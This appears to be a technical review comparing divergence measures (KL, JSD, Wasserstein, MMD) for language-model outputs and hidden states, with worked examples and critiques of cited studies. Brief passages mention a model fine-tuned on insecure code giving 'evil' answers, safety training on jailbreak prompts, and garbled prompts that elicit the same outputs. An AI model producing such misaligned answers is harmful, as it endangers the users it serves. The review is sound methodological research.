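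The hidden states from one prompt are not independent samples, because each one also depends on the tokens before it. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) therefore uses its statistic only to describe a set of such states, without the guarantees that hold for independent samples.

KL and JSD are of little use for comparing sets of hidden states, because they compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point, and two sets of hidden states almost never share a point. If each of the n vectors in a set has probability 1/n, and the sets share no vectors, KL is infinite and JSD is ln 2 whether the sets are close together or far apart.

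To get a more useful value, researchers would have to estimate the probability between the observed points, which are too sparse in thousands of dimensions. Dividing each of the 1,600 coordinates in the largest GPT-2 in half would create about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ cells, nearly all of them empty. Fitting a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution requires estimating 1.3 million variances and covariances. With a thousand vectors, the fitted distribution would have no width in at least 601 directions, so KL would usually be infinite again. Researchers can add some width, but the result then depends on how much they add.

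### Wasserstein distance between two samples

The Wasserstein distance needs only the distances between points. For two sets of n vectors, it is the average distance between partners in the cheapest pairing:

W(X, Y) = min over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_π(i)‖

In one dimension, the pairing that minimizes the average distance matches the smallest value in X with the smallest in Y, and so on in increasing order. For X = {4, 5, 6} and Y = {1, 5, 9}, the paired values are 3, 0 and 3 apart, so the distance between the sets is the average, 2. Both sets have a mean of 5, so comparing only their means would miss the difference in spread.

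As with the Wasserstein distance over answers, the researcher chooses the cost function. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in a Gemma 3 model trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance mostly tracked the length of the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.99 between averages over bins. Euclidean and cosine distance had correlations of opposite sign with how "evil" the model's answers were. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before comparing them would show whether length is responsible for the difference.

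### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD is the straight-line distance between the average features of two sets, where a feature is any number computed from a point. If the only feature is the value itself, both sets in the example average 5, so the MMD is zero. If we add the squared value as a second feature, its average is 25.7 for X and 35.7 for Y, so the MMD is 10.

A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two points and equals the dot product of their feature lists. Researchers can therefore use infinitely many features without computing any of them, because the squared distance depends only on average similarities:

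MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different points from X, and y and y′ are two different points from Y. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) used the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖₁/σ), where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates and σ is the median distance between points in the combined sample. The MMD is close to zero if σ is far too small, because no two points count as similar, or far too large, because all of them do.

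With σ = 3, the average similarity in the example is 0.65 within X, 0.20 within Y and 0.45 between them, which gives an MMD² estimate of −0.06. The true squared distance can't be negative, but the estimate is correct on average, so it must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is small. This result is no evidence that X and Y differ, although the Wasserstein distance for the same six numbers was 2.

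### How large a distance arises by chance

A permutation test checks whether the labels of the two sets matter:

1. Compute the distance between the two sets.
2. Pool all the points and divide them at random into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 999.
5. Count the random splits with a distance at least as large as the original one, add one, and divide by the number of splits plus one.

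The p-value is the fraction of splits whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. With only six points, we can check all 20 possible splits instead of drawing them at random. Every split has a Wasserstein distance of at least 2, and the average is 2.53, so the p-value is 1 and the observed distance of 2 is no evidence of a difference. If each value occurred 100 times, the observed distance would still be 2, but random splits would average only about 0.2.

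Small samples inflate the Wasserstein distance because two samples from the same distribution contain different points, which must be moved to turn one sample into the other. This inflation can be large in high dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has 1,600 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random states are then about 57 apart, and the distance between two samples of 100 is roughly 55, although the true distance is zero. Shifting one whole sample by 10 units would raise the measured distance by only about 1.

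More data reduces this error very slowly. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a bound on the error proportional to n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. In 1,600 dimensions, going from 100 points to 10,000 lowers the bound by 0.3%. Hidden states probably vary along far fewer directions. If they vary along 20, the same increase would lower the bound by 21%. A raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the distances between random splits of the same size.

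The test also assumes that the points are independent. If the 100 copies of each value in the example came from one text that repeats itself, they would be no more informative than a single copy, but the p-value would still be tiny. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) demonstrates this problem. The researchers divided tasks into two groups alphabetically, a deliberately meaningless split, and trained a classifier on a model's internal activations to tell the groups apart. The p-value was 0.0001 when they shuffled the labels of single examples and included examples from every task in both the training and test data, but 0.228 when they held out whole tasks. Examples from one task resemble each other, so the task is the right unit to shuffle.

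### Retrieved text and the response to it

Oblovatny and colleagues compared the tokens of a prompt with those of the model's response. The prompts contained retrieved text that the response was supposed to follow. They expected a hallucinated response, one that the text doesn't support, to lie further from the prompt than a faithful one. They used the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, instead of full hidden states. Using labelled examples, they selected up to six heads that best separated hallucinated responses from faithful ones.

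A wild bootstrap replaced the permutation test because neighbouring tokens are not independent. It gives each token a random weight, with similar weights for neighbours, and multiplies each similarity in the MMD by the weights of the two tokens. With the settings used, the correlation between weights is 0.37 for adjacent tokens and 0.05 for tokens three apart, so the method allows for dependence over only a few tokens. In eight of nine comparisons with the permutation test, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.03. In the ninth, it raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78.

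The table shows the AUROC for telling hallucinated responses from faithful ones.

| Data | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MS MARCO, questions with longer texts | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| XSum, summaries | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DM and recent news, summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

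The method works well on SQuAD but is not much better than chance on summaries. On MS MARCO, a simple baseline using the entropy of the output reached 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62, so the MMD added little.

The score for each head is one minus the p-value, chosen to make texts of different lengths comparable. But for the same true distance, a longer text gives a lower p-value, so the score can still depend on length. The p-value did better than the raw MMD in 11 of 15 comparisons.

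The choice of heads matters more. To avoid needing labelled hallucinations, the team also selected heads using sentence pairs labelled for whether one contradicts the other. For Llama-2-13B, the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.94 when the pairs came from the SNLI dataset but 0.43, which is worse than guessing, when they came from MNLI.

### Correct and incorrect answers

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) compares correct and hallucinated responses to the same question. Ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 200 questions 150 times each. One of the questions was who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2022. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the responses. A separate small encoder turned each response into a vector of 384 numbers, so these vectors are not hidden states of the models that wrote the responses.

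The researchers measured the distances between all pairs of correct responses and between all pairs of hallucinated ones, then computed the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two lists. This tests whether one kind of response is more scattered than the other, not whether the two kinds lie in different places. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {101, 102, 103} would score zero because the distances within each set are the same.

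The labels were shuffled 100 times for each question. In Gemma-2-9B, the observed distance exceeded the shuffled baseline for 81.5% of questions, the lowest share of the ten models. The average share was 87.6%, and the average distance was 1.02, compared with 0.34 after shuffling. The baseline appears to be the mean of the shuffled distances. A question with no real difference would exceed that mean about half the time, so 81.5% is not the share of questions with a significant difference.

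Shuffling is particularly useful here because the groups were so unequal. The researchers kept questions with as few as five correct responses, which give only ten pairwise distances. The random splits have the same group sizes, so they include the noise that small groups cause.

Correct responses were generally closer together, which Ricco and colleagues interpret as a geometric signature of hallucination. A simpler explanation is that a question about who won Wimbledon has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so correct responses are more alike. Ricco and colleagues also used Wasserstein distances to classify new responses, with an average accuracy of 87%. But about 81% of responses were hallucinated, so labelling every response as hallucinated would be nearly as accurate. For Mistral-7B, it would be slightly more accurate, at 88% compared with 87%.

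Chen and colleagues compared hidden states from correct and incorrect attempts at the same maths problem, using the last-layer states from spans of 100 tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each span, they found the smallest Wasserstein distance to any span from an attempt with the opposite outcome. They also had the model finish the attempt 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer.

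Averaged over all problems, the distance rose and the success rate fell over the course of an attempt, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between them. Much of this correlation reflects position in the attempt, because both measures change as the attempt gets longer. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 to −0.225. Changes between consecutive spans are better evidence of a link. When the success rate changed noticeably, the distance tended to move in the opposite direction, with a moderate correlation of −0.42.

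The average distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of positions and 0.75 in the last. The early distance was therefore nearly nine tenths of the late distance, even though the attempts should differ least at the beginning. Sampling error could account for much of the early distance.

The smallest distance also depends on how many attempts a span is compared with. If four of the eight attempts are correct, a span from a wrong attempt is compared with four attempts, and its smallest distance will tend to be lower than if only one were correct. Wrong attempts at hard problems would therefore get larger distances even if the hidden states contained no information about the quality of the reasoning. Comparing every span with the same number of opposing attempts would remove this effect.

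The distance was still useful in training. SHEAR, the team's training method, gives more weight to tokens in spans that are far from the opposing attempts. It raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.2 for the same Qwen model, and by 1.5 points for each of two other models. MMD worked nearly as well as the Wasserstein distance. Using the cosine distance between the average hidden states of two spans gave a score of 48.4, slightly below the 48.8 of ordinary training. That gap is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that cosine distance lowers the score.

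### One token at neighbouring layers

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compares a token's hidden state at one layer with its state two layers later. It applies a softmax to each vector and computes the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions. It also computes the cosine similarity and averages both measures over the tokens of an answer. The experiment covers six models and questions in English and Arabic.

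The Wasserstein distances mostly reflected the model's architecture. They peaked in the middle layers in Allam, rose gradually in Ministral, and spiked in the early layers in Qwen2.5 and Silma. They changed across layers in similar ways for hallucinated and correct answers. Cosine similarity separated the two kinds of answer better, particularly in the upper layers of several models.

This is at most weak evidence against the Wasserstein distance in general, because the softmax turns a single vector into a distribution over its own coordinates. Coordinate 5 of a hidden state is no closer in meaning to coordinate 6 than to coordinate 900, so there is no natural distance between coordinates over which to move probability. A program could compare the sorted values, but it would treat (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) as identical. Cosine similarity compares each coordinate with the same coordinate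 in the other vector.

The conclusion is also based on plots of representative examples. A detector trained on both hidden-state measures had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80 on English questions, depending on the model. Training it on each measure separately would show which one helps.

### Two sets of prompts

None of these four studies compares the hidden states of two sets of prompts. Oblovatny and colleagues compare a prompt with its response, Ricco and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compare responses, and Alansari and colleagues compare layers. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) uses MMD to compare a given response with others sampled at different temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. These studies help show how the distances behave, but they provide no direct evidence that either distance can tell two kinds of prompt apart.

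*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) compares a Llama model's activations for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, using the average Euclidean distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) at every layer. After safety training, the two sets of activations were further apart, especially in the later layers. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model had become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the Euclidean distance would also increase if the hidden-state vectors got longer, and the JSD depends on how the vectors are converted to probabilities.

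The study with the alphabetical control also compared prompts from knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but it used a classifier on the activations instead of a distance. In five models, this classifier scored 0.78 to 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only short sequences of words or letters from the prompts scored 0.70 and 0.77. Using the activations therefore gave only slightly better scores than using the text alone, and a Wasserstein distance or MMD between the two sets of activations could reflect the same differences in wording.

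Matched prompts would make such a distance easier to interpret. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests whether two system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, lead to different responses. It uses the same questions under both prompts and shuffles responses only within each question, so differences between questions can't affect the result. Researchers could do the same with hidden states by pairing each harmful request with a harmless rewrite, as Wang and colleagues did for their classifiers. They would compute the distance between the two sets, then randomly swap the labels within each pair and recompute it.

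## Choosing a divergence and reading its value

The studies in the previous sections chose their measures for different reasons. The table lists at least one study for each kind of comparison.

| Study | What it compared | Measure | Reason for the choice | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts have evil twins* | Readable and garbled prompts | KL over whole responses | The readable prompt is the reference, and a search can minimize KL from samples | Garbled prompts can lead to similar responses |
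| Melamed and colleagues | The same kind of pairs, layer by layer | KL | It extends the search's measure to every layer | The pairs converge sharply in the last layers |
| Scott and colleagues | One word in two meanings, layer by layer | KL and cosine distance | To set predictions against hidden states | Predictions diverge late while hidden states partly converge |
| *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* | Conversations with and without demographic cues | JSD | It is symmetric, bounded and stable | Some layers carry the effect of the cues |
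| Du and colleagues | A question with and without added context | KL | It gives the change in the answer in nats | Models are less easily swayed about familiar entities |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A question with and without added context | Wasserstein distance to a target | It shows the direction of the change | Context can move answers away from the target |
| Sadrieh | One question in several wordings | Average pairwise JSD | One of the training penalties has the same form | Low JSD did not ensure stable quality on new tasks |
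| Nikolenko and colleagues | Harmful and ordinary requests | Entropy, with no divergence between prompts | A trend needs only one number per token and layer | The trend reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful |
| Oblovatny and colleagues | The tokens of a prompt and of its response | MMD | It works for sets of vectors that share no points | Unsupported responses lie further from the prompt in some datasets |

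Values from different rows are not comparable because the measures have different scales. The conclusions also depend on how the researchers chose their pairs, especially in the two studies that tracked KL across layers.

### Two layer profiles with opposite endings

Garbled prompts and their readable originals became more similar in the last few layers, while the two uses of an ambiguous word became less similar as measured by KL divergence. The choice of pairs could produce both patterns, so they don't establish that late layers merge prompts with the same meaning and separate prompts with different meanings.

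Suppose the KL divergence is 6 nats in the middle layers for all pairs of prompts. At the last layer, it is 2 nats for the half of the pairs with similar outputs and 12 for the half with different outputs. The average over all pairs is almost flat, rising from 6 to 7. A researcher who keeps only the pairs with similar outputs sees a fall from 6 to 2, and one who keeps only the pairs with different outputs sees a rise from 6 to 12. They see opposite trends in the same model because they selected pairs by output, and the meaning of the prompts played no part.

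In the real studies, researchers did most of the selection before the final filter. Melamed and colleagues searched for prompts with a low output divergence and then discarded those above 10 nats. Between 44% and 96% of the 1,200 prompts passed, depending on the model. Scott and colleagues wrote sentences that ought to continue differently, so their threshold of 0.5 nats removed little. Of 190 candidate homonym pairs, 156 to 167 remained, and some of the others failed because of how the tokenizer split the word.

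The start of a profile also depends on the experimental design. The two uses of an ambiguous word share a token at the position studied, while a garbled prompt often ends in a different token from its original. The useful information is therefore in the middle of the profile and in how suddenly it changes, not in the values at the two ends.

The lenses differed as well, because Melamed and colleagues applied the model's final normalization, which Scott and colleagues may have left out.

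A better test would compare pairs with the same output divergence, such as garbled prompts that score 5 nats and ordinary paraphrases that also score 5. If the paraphrases diverged just as much in the middle layers, the divergence there would not be a sign of garbling. Plotting the pairs that failed the filter would also help, and the researchers have already computed most of what is needed.

### Why KL can rise like a step

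A sudden change in KL does not always mean that the model changed suddenly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved a hidden state of GPT-2 Small away from its original value in 100 equal steps. When they did this at the last layer, just before the unembedding, KL stayed nearly flat at first and then rose sharply, although no layers remained to cause a jump. They suggest that KL itself or the softmax may produce this shape.

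An example with two possible tokens shows how this happens. The first token's logit starts 5 above the second's and ends 5 below it, and the logits change at a constant rate. KL and JSD compare the distribution at each point with the starting distribution.

| Share of the path | Lead of the first token (logits) | KL (nats) | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
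| 50% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 75% | −2.5 | 2.52 | 0.54 |
| 100% | −5 | 4.93 | 0.65 |

The first quarter of the path adds 0.06 nats to KL and the last quarter adds 2.4. At the start, the first token has over 99% of the probability, so halving its lead hardly changes the distribution. JSD also starts flat but levels off again as it nears its maximum, so it looks even more like a step.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore used the Euclidean distance between final hidden states as their main measure. When they pushed the hidden state at layer 1 instead, this distance rose linearly at first and then more steeply, so part of the jump does come from the model. The early slope was hard to see with KL.

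The same effect could partly explain why the garbled prompts' late return looks so sharp. If the logits of the two prompts approached each other steadily over ten layers, KL would not fall steadily. Plotting the distance between the logits, or between the hidden states, next to KL would show how sudden the change was.

### Which divergence for which question

KL is the best choice when one prompt is the reference and rare tokens matter. Suppose a company changes its standing instructions to a model and wants to know whether the model now produces text it would almost never have produced before. If a token had a probability of one in a billion under the old instructions and has 1% under the new ones, it adds 0.16 nats to KL(new‖old) but only 0.0035 nats to JSD. The direction matters too, because KL(old‖new) would be only about 0.01 nats in total if nothing else changed.

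This sensitivity becomes a problem when the probabilities of rare outcomes are unreliable or missing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which used KL to measure how much a model relied on shortcuts, found that the score became unstable once the model was nearly certain of its answers. KL then depends mostly on the size of tiny probabilities, as in the film title example.

Missing probabilities are common because many commercial models return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses JSD for this reason. Its method interrupts a model's reasoning at several points, asks for the final answer and compares the probabilities of the top 20 answer tokens. With KL, a single token that drops off the list could determine which point shows the largest change.

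*LESS Is More* (2026) merges all tokens outside the top lists into one symbol instead of dropping them. It uses JSD rather than KL partly because a bounded scale makes it easier to use one threshold for different tasks and models. Merging can only lower the JSD, by at most 0.035 nats if the listed tokens have 95% of the probability, which is the same limit as for the film titles. However, the method needs the probability of every listed token under both prompts. If a token is on only one of two top-20 lists, a researcher knows only that its probability under the other prompt is no higher than the lowest probability on that prompt's list.

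Total variation has the same advantages as JSD and is easier to explain. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.55, total variation is 0.05, which means that 5% of the answers change from "no" to "yes". The JSD is 0.00125 nats, which has no similarly simple interpretation. JSD is more useful for adding up information or comparing more than two prompts at once.

When some answers are closer together than others, the Wasserstein distance is worth the extra work. KL, JSD and total variation can be the same whether a film rating moves from 7 to 8 or from 7 to 1. A numbered scale has natural distances between answers, but for answers in words someone has to choose them. In the dictionary experiment, the distances came from an embedding model, and a nearly complete change of answer gave a Wasserstein distance of only 0.042. Reporting total variation as well would reveal such cases.

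If the hypothesis is about a particular answer, the measure should be specific to that answer, as the targeted persuasion score is. The change in the answer's probability or log-probability is often sufficient.

Very small divergences need careful arithmetic, whichever measure is used. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's KL function on 32,477 connections inside GPT-2 Small. Each connection's score was the KL divergence between the model's output with and without it. In ordinary 32-bit precision, 19.3% of the scores on a task about names were wrong, meaning negative or more than 10% off, as were 45.8% on a task about comparing numbers. With one 16-bit format, the share on the name task rose to 81.4%. Computing KL from the logits left no wrong scores on the name task at any of the three precisions tested. The 32-bit errors did not affect the 1,000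 highest scores, so they matter mainly when checking whether two similar prompts differ at all.

### KL against the logit difference

Research on activation patching has compared KL with a much simpler measure, the logit difference. For example, after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a good model continues with "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

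KL measures how much the whole prediction changed, while the logit difference measures which of two names the model prefers, so one can change substantially when the other barely changes. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.4, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.5 together. Adding 2 to the logits of both names leaves the logit difference the same, but the KL divergence from the original output is 0.43 nats. If "Mary" instead has a probability of 0.002 and "John" 0.001, swapping the two probabilities reverses the sign of the logit difference, but KL is only 0.0007 nats.

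Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared KL and the logit difference with the probability of the right name. They patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time and checked which heads stood out under each measure. Earlier research had identified the heads involved in this task, including two that work against the right answer. When the second prompt differed only in a name, they found these two heads with both KL and the logit difference, but only one of them with probability. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, a drop that barely counted as unusual.

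The measures agreed less when Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the name instead of replacing it. Using the logit difference, they found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, compared with two using KL. KL and probability also made a helpful head look harmful. They recommend the logit difference because it isn't affected by components that make every name more likely. They advise against probability but consider KL reasonable for finding circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task.

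Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They favor it mainly because each component adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a sum of these contributions. An extra 2 logits, however, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They recommend KL divergence for comparing the full output. It has the advantage of counting every departure from the original output, helpful or harmful, but this includes changes the researcher may not care about.

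Like the change in probability, the KL from a given logit shift depends on the starting probability. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.5 and a new prompt lowers the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 1, KL is 0.12 nats. If the starting probability is 0.99, the same shift gives 0.007 nats. Measured by KL, a prompt would therefore appear far more influential on uncertain questions, even if it shifts the logits equally on all of them.

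The logit difference can make a patch that simply damages the model look like an improvement, because the damage makes all answers more equal and so reduces a wrong answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. The measure also requires two answers chosen in advance, so it can't be used for open questions.

More recent papers still differ on which measure to use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the logit difference as the general recommendation, but also summarizes research in which each combination of method and measure found a different, incomplete set of heads for the John and Mary task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probability as its basic measure and lists the logit difference and KL as alternatives. For two prompts with two competing answers, the logit difference seems the better main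 measure, with KL as a check for other changes.

### What to compare a score with

A JSD value is hard to interpret without baselines. Suppose the JSD between a conversation with and without a demographic cue is 0.12 nats. If harmless rewordings of the conversation score 0.10, the cue has almost no effect beyond that of rewording, but if they score 0.01, the cue has a clear effect. A second baseline from unrelated conversations shows how high scores go in practice. Even these scores can be well below the theoretical maximum, because answers to unrelated questions often start with the same word.

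The average score can mislead because a few rewordings may score very high. The share of rewordings that score at least as high as the cue is more informative. The rewordings must also go through the same steps as the pairs of interest, including any filter on the output.

The two prompts should differ only in what is being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation shows where it processes the language. A divergence between "The Louvre is in" and the Italian translation would reflect both the landmark and the language.

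The researcher should also control for length and position. If a cue adds 20 words, the control should add 20 neutral words, and both prompts should end in the same token if the researcher reads the hidden state there. Scores for whole responses should cover the same number of tokens.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a control prompt. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, certain heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name in an ordinary sentence. With noise added to the other name, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. With the wrong name in place of noise, they behaved normally and attended to the new name. A baseline from noisy or scrambled prompts would therefore include the effects of input unlike anything in the model's training data.

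Temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, also changes the score. Lowering it has the same effect as multiplying the logits, which raised KL in the earlier example with "account" and "manager". It is simplest to compute every divergence at a temperature of 1, even if the model generates responses at a different temperature.

A layer comparison needs a baseline at every layer, because the distance between any two prompts tends to change with depth. If the divergence doubles between layers 10 and 20 for both the pairs of interest and simple rewordings, the increase is not evidence about the property under study. Researchers should report every layer they tested. If they want to name a best layer, they should choose it using half of the prompts and measure its divergence on the other half, since the highest of 32 noisy values is usually an overestimate.

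The last step is to compute a confidence interval for the average score across prompts. A simple method is to randomly draw as many pairs as the study has, with replacement, average their scores, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those averages. With 50 pairs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 nats, it extends about 0.04 nats in each direction. If several pairs come from the same template, the draw should pick whole templates instead of single pairs, just as a permutation test should shuffle whole tasks. A plot of the individual scores is also useful because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns, a good average can hide failures on single inputs.

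### Similar predictions from different representations

Even a carefully calibrated score of nearly zero does not show that two sets of hidden states are alike. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for pairs of models. If two models make exactly the same predictions for every input, their last hidden states must be the same up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided that the vectors in each model span the whole space. But if there is even a small KL divergence between their predictions, their last hidden states can be very different, even allowing for such a map.

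The proof builds two such models. A small version has two-dimensional hidden states and four possible tokens, each with its own unembedding vector. These vectors point in four directions around a circle, in the order cat, dog, car, bus in the first model and cat, car, dog, bus in the second. Every hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct token's unembedding vector.

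Both models therefore give the right token the same probability and differ only on the others. After a text about a cat, "dog" and "bus" share second place in the first model, while "car" and "bus" share it in the second. When the token vectors have length 3, the KL divergence between the models is 0.13 nats. Longer vectors give the right token a larger share of the probability, so the difference on the other tokens contributes less to the KL divergence, which falls to 0.00007 nats at length 12. The hidden states have not changed, and no linear map can turn one order into the other. A linear map always keeps opposite vectors opposite, and "cat" and "car" are opposite each other in the first model but not in the second.

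In the paper's simulation, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as the vectors grew from length 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The researchers also found reordered neighbours in real image classifiers. In one training run, the hidden states for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another between those for cars and horses. But the KL divergence between these two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were not nearly identical. In another experiment, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that the extreme case may be rare in large models.

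Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that does limit how far the representations can differ. For each label, they take the logarithm of its probability relative to a reference label and divide it by its standard deviation over all inputs. They measure how much the gap between the two models' values varies from input to input, and keep the largest result over the labels. They repeat this with inputs and labels swapped. An unlikely label counts as much as a likely one, so the distance stayed at 1.32 throughout the simulation while KL approached zero.

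If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in a hidden state and complete dissimilarity is 1. This bound is weak for large models. For the largest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 1,600 entries, it is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0003. Even the small image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be useful.

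A follow-up uses a simpler measure, the Euclidean distance between the two models' logits after shifting each set to average zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small logit distance implies nearly linearly related representations. KL gives the same guarantee only if no probability is too small. If every token has a probability of at least τ, then

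(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

For GPT-2's vocabulary, τ can be at most 1/50,257, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of one millionth of a nat would still allow a logit distance of almost 5. JSD is not much better. The bound in the other direction is much tighter, because KL is at most half the squared logit distance.

Only part of this applies to comparing two prompts in one model. The model uses the same token vectors for every prompt, so they can't be rearranged between prompts. If two prompts give the same next-token distribution, all their logits differ by the same constant, and their last hidden states must be equal after the final normalization, again provided that the token vectors span the space. The hidden states also share the same coordinates, so the comparison doesn't need to allow for a linear map between them.

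The reason for the failure does carry over. KL gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose two prompts both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9999 and differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001. The JSD is at most 0.00007 nats, yet the logits of thousands of other tokens may differ by 10 or more, and the hidden states may be far apart. Those differences can matter later, for example when the model continues after "Paris" and attends to this position.

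The theorem also covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues point out that extending it to earlier layers would require new results on when the output determines those layers. In earlier layers, two prompts can differ in many ways that later layers remove, as the garbled prompts do. To learn whether a model represents two prompts alike, a researcher should therefore measure the hidden states at several layers and against a baseline, and use the output divergence only to judge whether the predictions agree.
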